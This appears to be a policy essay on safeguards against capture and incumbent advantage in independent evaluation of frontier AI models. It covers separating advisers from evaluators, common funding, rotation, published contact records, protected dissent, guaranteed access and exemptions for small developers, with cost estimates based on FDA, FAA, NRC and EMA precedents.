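The head of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, accused the dominant American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). 李 reports that some people in the industry fear the authority will become a barrier to entry, especially for open-source developers.

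Neither Amodei's plan nor the one from Nguyen and colleagues had become law by December 2026. The White House accord differs from the Nguyen plan because, under the accord, each company hires its own auditor. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, from November, would have government agencies define hazard levels and place independent examiners inside companies. On 1 December, Traders Magazine's *Long-Term Stock Exchange Files Proposed AI Safety Standards With The SEC* (2026) announced the exchange's plan for annual independent examinations of companies' AI safeguards.

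### Ten safeguards and two problems

Any of these bodies could adopt the safeguards in the table, which shows the likely effect of each on capture and incumbent advantage, the two problems that critics of early engagement raise.

| Safeguard | Reviewer commitment | Incumbent advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Different people advise and evaluate | Reduces it | Worsens it if developers pay for the extra hours |
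| A common fund pays assigned evaluators | Little effect | Reduces it if large firms pay more |
| Rotation | Probably reduces it | Worsens it if developers pay for relearning |
| Published contact record | Makes it easier to detect | Reduces it, since newcomers can read earlier advice |
| Written advice that binds neither side | Little effect alone | Little effect |
| No rewards for meeting a developer's schedule | Little effect | Little effect |
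| Protected dissent | Limits the harm | Little effect |
| Limits on industry jobs | Little effect | Little effect |
| Guaranteed access | Little effect | Reduces it if small firms can also get an evaluator |
| Scaled fees and public guidance | Little effect | Reduces it |

Several safeguards do little about either problem but help with others, such as hope of a job or fear of losing access.

### Different people for advice and evaluation

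One safeguard is to have somebody else judge the result when an AI evaluator has advised a company on how to design a safety test or fix a weakness. The European Ombudsman recommended separating advice from evaluation in this way for medicines, as far as possible. The evidence for doing so is indirect. People in experiments modestly favoured their own earlier choices, and supervisors gave higher ratings to workers they had helped to hire.

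Separation can fail if the new evaluators feel bound by what their organisation has already said, as one FDA reviewer did after the agency approved eteplirsen. New evaluators may also be too harsh, because they get no credit for the earlier work but could be blamed for a disaster. The most common objection is that there aren't enough experts.

Suppose that advising on a model takes four specialists, one for each of the dangers on Amodei's list, and that evaluating it takes either the same four or four others. Each specialist needs 100 hours to learn how the model and the company's systems work. The last column uses the NRC's standard rate of $337 an hour.

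| Rule | Specialists needed | Hours of learning | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same four do both jobs | 4 | 400 | – |
| At least one evaluator must be new | 5 | 500 | $33,700 |
| All four evaluators must be new | 8 | 800 | $134,800 |

Nobody can follow either rule if only four suitable people exist. But a reviewing body that can't find a fifth specialist has a bigger problem than bias, since one illness would hold up its work. A shortage in one field also doesn't justify using the same people in the others. If there is only one suitable expert on loss of control, that person can do both jobs while the other three evaluators are new, which takes seven people in total.

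The shortage also looks less serious once the body handles many models. Suppose six companies each release a model every three months, and that both advice and evaluation take a team of four 30 days. That makes 24 models a year:

24 × (30 + 30) = 1,440 team-days

Even if nobody took a day off, the body would need about four teams, or 16 people, to avoid the queues that Sacks predicted. The team that advised on one company's model could evaluate another's, so full separation would need no extra specialists. It would still require the extra hours of learning, and scheduling would be harder.

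A shortage of experts is a good reason to worry about whether the body can do its job at all, but a weaker reason to let people judge their own advice. METR's team at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have six people each, which suggests that this small field can already supply two teams, although their skills may not match.

Requiring one new evaluator is easy but may not achieve much, because the other three can outvote the newcomer and know the model better. The rule would work better if the newcomer wrote a separate opinion that the reviewing body had to publish. In AI, the embedded team could gather evidence inside the company, and people who had never worked there could write the final assessment.

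### Who pays, who gets assigned and for how long

Paying evaluators from a common fund and assigning them to companies has the best experimental support of any safeguard here. The experiment, conducted with factories in Gujarat, combined these two steps with surprise repeat measurements, so an AI version should also have a second team repeat a sample of the tests.

The cost looks manageable. At the NRC's rate, the staff time for METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic would cost about $370,000. Two such assessments at each of six companies would cost about $4.4 million a year, or $740,000 per company, excluding computing and repeat tests.

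A common fund fails to keep evaluators independent if the companies that pay into it also control it. They could, for example, approve only friendly evaluators, and random assignment would then still give every company a friendly one. Random assignment may also send a biology specialist to a company whose main problem is cybersecurity, so the fund would need a separate list of evaluators for each field.

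The study of FDA inspections and device recalls provides decent support for rotation. Recall risk was lower when an investigator returned after a colleague's visit, which supports alternating evaluators over permanently reassigning them. Alternating would also make more use of what they had learned.

Rotating evaluators means that each new one has to learn the developer's systems from scratch, which could take a lot of work at an AI company with complicated internal systems. Rotation would also do little to keep reviewers independent if the replacement came from the same small organisation, shared its views and was friendly with the previous evaluator. Alternating between organisations, such as METR one year and Apollo the next, would be a stronger safeguard, but only if each could publicly disagree with the other.

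### Records, advice and bonuses

The case for recording contacts between regulators and developers comes from the gaps in the FDA's files on Aduhelm. House investigators counted 115 contacts, and writing them up at 20 minutes each would have taken about 38 hours.

It is harder to decide what to record. Embedded assessors talk to a company's staff all day, so they couldn't log every conversation. A workable rule might cover any exchange in which:

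- an evaluator explains what would satisfy them
- the company refuses or limits access
- the company asks for a change to a test or a report

People could evade the record by talking at a conference, and some would speak less frankly if they knew others would read their words. Publishing the record only after the decision reduces this loss of frankness and protects commercial secrets. American AI evaluators don't make a formal decision, so publication could follow the model's release, or happen on a fixed date if the company uses the model only internally. *Bridging the Expertise Gap* (von Knebel) describes a related practice in Peru, where two regulators publish a table of the comments they received on a proposed rule and explain why they accepted or rejected each one.

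Advice should also be in writing, so that a new evaluator can see what a colleague told the company. Making advice non-binding, as the EMA already does, gives evaluators no reason to change their minds, even though they are free to. Critics of the EMA's advice still worried that experts would feel bound by it, and people in the escalation experiments favoured their earlier choices even though nothing bound them to those choices.

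Non-binding advice is risky for developers, especially small ones. A start-up that spends its last money on the test an evaluator suggested can't pay for another if it later learns that the test was the wrong one. Evaluators could promise to explain in writing any departure from earlier advice, but having to explain their own reversals would make changing course more embarrassing. They would then be more committed to their earlier advice, which is what making it non-binding is meant to prevent. Having a new evaluator write the explanation would avoid most of this problem.

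A ban on rewarding staff for meeting a developer's schedule has few drawbacks and is easy to justify. The 2020 aviation law already imposes one at the FAA. Managers lose one way of speeding up slow reviews, though they could still set targets for answering letters and holding meetings. The ban can't stop managers from promoting the staff who cause the least trouble. It also doesn't remove every bias, since agents in one experiment favoured their clients even when they earned a flat fee.

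### Dissent and future jobs

Protected dissent means that an expert can record an objection and send it to someone outside the chain of command without risking their job. The evidence comes from individual cases. The FDA's statisticians stopped getting invitations to the Aduhelm working group, and FAA managers overruled specialists who objected to the 737 MAX's rudder cable. In both cases the experts had already spoken up, so protecting them from punishment wouldn't have been enough unless the decision-makers also listened.

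Publishing dissents alongside the verdict would give reviewers a reason to voice disagreement. It would also slow some decisions, and a stubborn expert might object to everything. For AI, protection for people who speak up also needs to cover the company's employees. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October, some of their former colleagues may wonder what they can safely tell METR, an outside evaluator. A legal right to speak to an approved evaluator would help, with an exception for secrets that the evaluator doesn't need.

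The evidence for limiting regulators' moves to industry jobs is mixed. von Knebel cites evidence that commissioners who later went to work in industry became more supportive of it in their last year in office. Other studies he cites found that companies often prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, perhaps because toughness signals competence. If so, the hope of an industry job could make some officials stricter.

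Many good candidates would refuse a job as an AI evaluator if they had to wait two years after leaving before joining a developer, because they would give up a great deal of money. De Chiara and Schwarz find that blanket bans are usually inefficient, which suggests a narrower rule, such as a ban on joining a company whose model one has reviewed in the past year. Such a rule can still fail because the evaluator may favour a possible future employer long before anyone makes an offer. Nguyen and colleagues would combine conflict-of-interest rules with stable careers and scholarships, so that fewer evaluators want to leave.

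People also move from industry into government. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, because he had once worked for Anthropic. The next director resigned after about three months. A strict rule against industry experience would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models.

### Access that a company can't withdraw

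No study has measured how much guaranteed access improves an evaluation. The case for it rests mostly on logic, since an evaluator can't judge evidence it never sees, such as the Boeing simulator result that apparently never reached the FAA.

A contract could guarantee an evaluator access for several years, as Nguyen and colleagues suggest, and cover models that the company uses only internally. A law would be stronger, because if testing were compulsory, as Amodei proposes, a company that shut out its evaluator couldn't release the model.

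Each additional person given access increases the risk that secrets will leak, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with access to every leading developer would become a prime target for spies. A company can also technically honour the guarantee of access by sending thousands of documents while making the few people who understand them unavailable. Transluce's promise to publish each request and OpenAI's answer is an easy way to discourage this.

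### Keeping small developers in

The EMA's fee discount for smaller companies is a better model for keeping early engagement open to small firms than the NRC's discount, which rich companies can also claim. The best evidence that guidance helps newcomers comes from the FDA's breakthrough programme, but nobody has shown that lower fees themselves caused more small firms to succeed.

If small firms get a discount, somebody else has to pay for it, and a large company might try to claim it through a small subsidiary. Counting the parent company's money when deciding who qualifies would prevent that. Regulatory sandboxes, which let companies try out products under supervision and with looser rules, can also help newcomers. But von Knebel warns that sandboxes can cost six figures to run and may favour the firms that get a place.

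Published guidance is probably better value because a regulator can answer a question once for everybody. An evaluator that tells one company what a good test for biological risk looks like could publish the same answer with the company's secrets removed. In AI, the main danger of publishing is that developers will train their models to pass the tests. Evaluators can reduce this danger by publishing their methods and standards but keeping the test questions secret.

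Small developers would gain most from an exemption, and the plans define it differently. Hassabis would exempt models that score below a benchmark threshold. But techtrenches.dev cites an estimate from the research group Epoch AI that initial training becomes roughly three times as efficient every year. At that rate, a start-up three years from now could reach today's threshold with about 4% of the computing it takes today, and would face the full review unless the body had raised the threshold. Large companies that pay for the body would have little reason to press it to do so quickly.

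Anthropic's proposed rules would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research and development. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further, arguing that the rules should depend mainly on the company, for example on its annual spending. They point out that training compute is a poor guide to ability, since OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many larger ones in coding and mathematics.

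A spending threshold protects start-ups better than a benchmark does, but it would let a small company with a dangerous model escape review. A compromise would be to give small developers a short, free test for the worst dangers and require the same full review that Google would face only if the model showed alarming capabilities. A start-up with a harmless product would then lose a few days.
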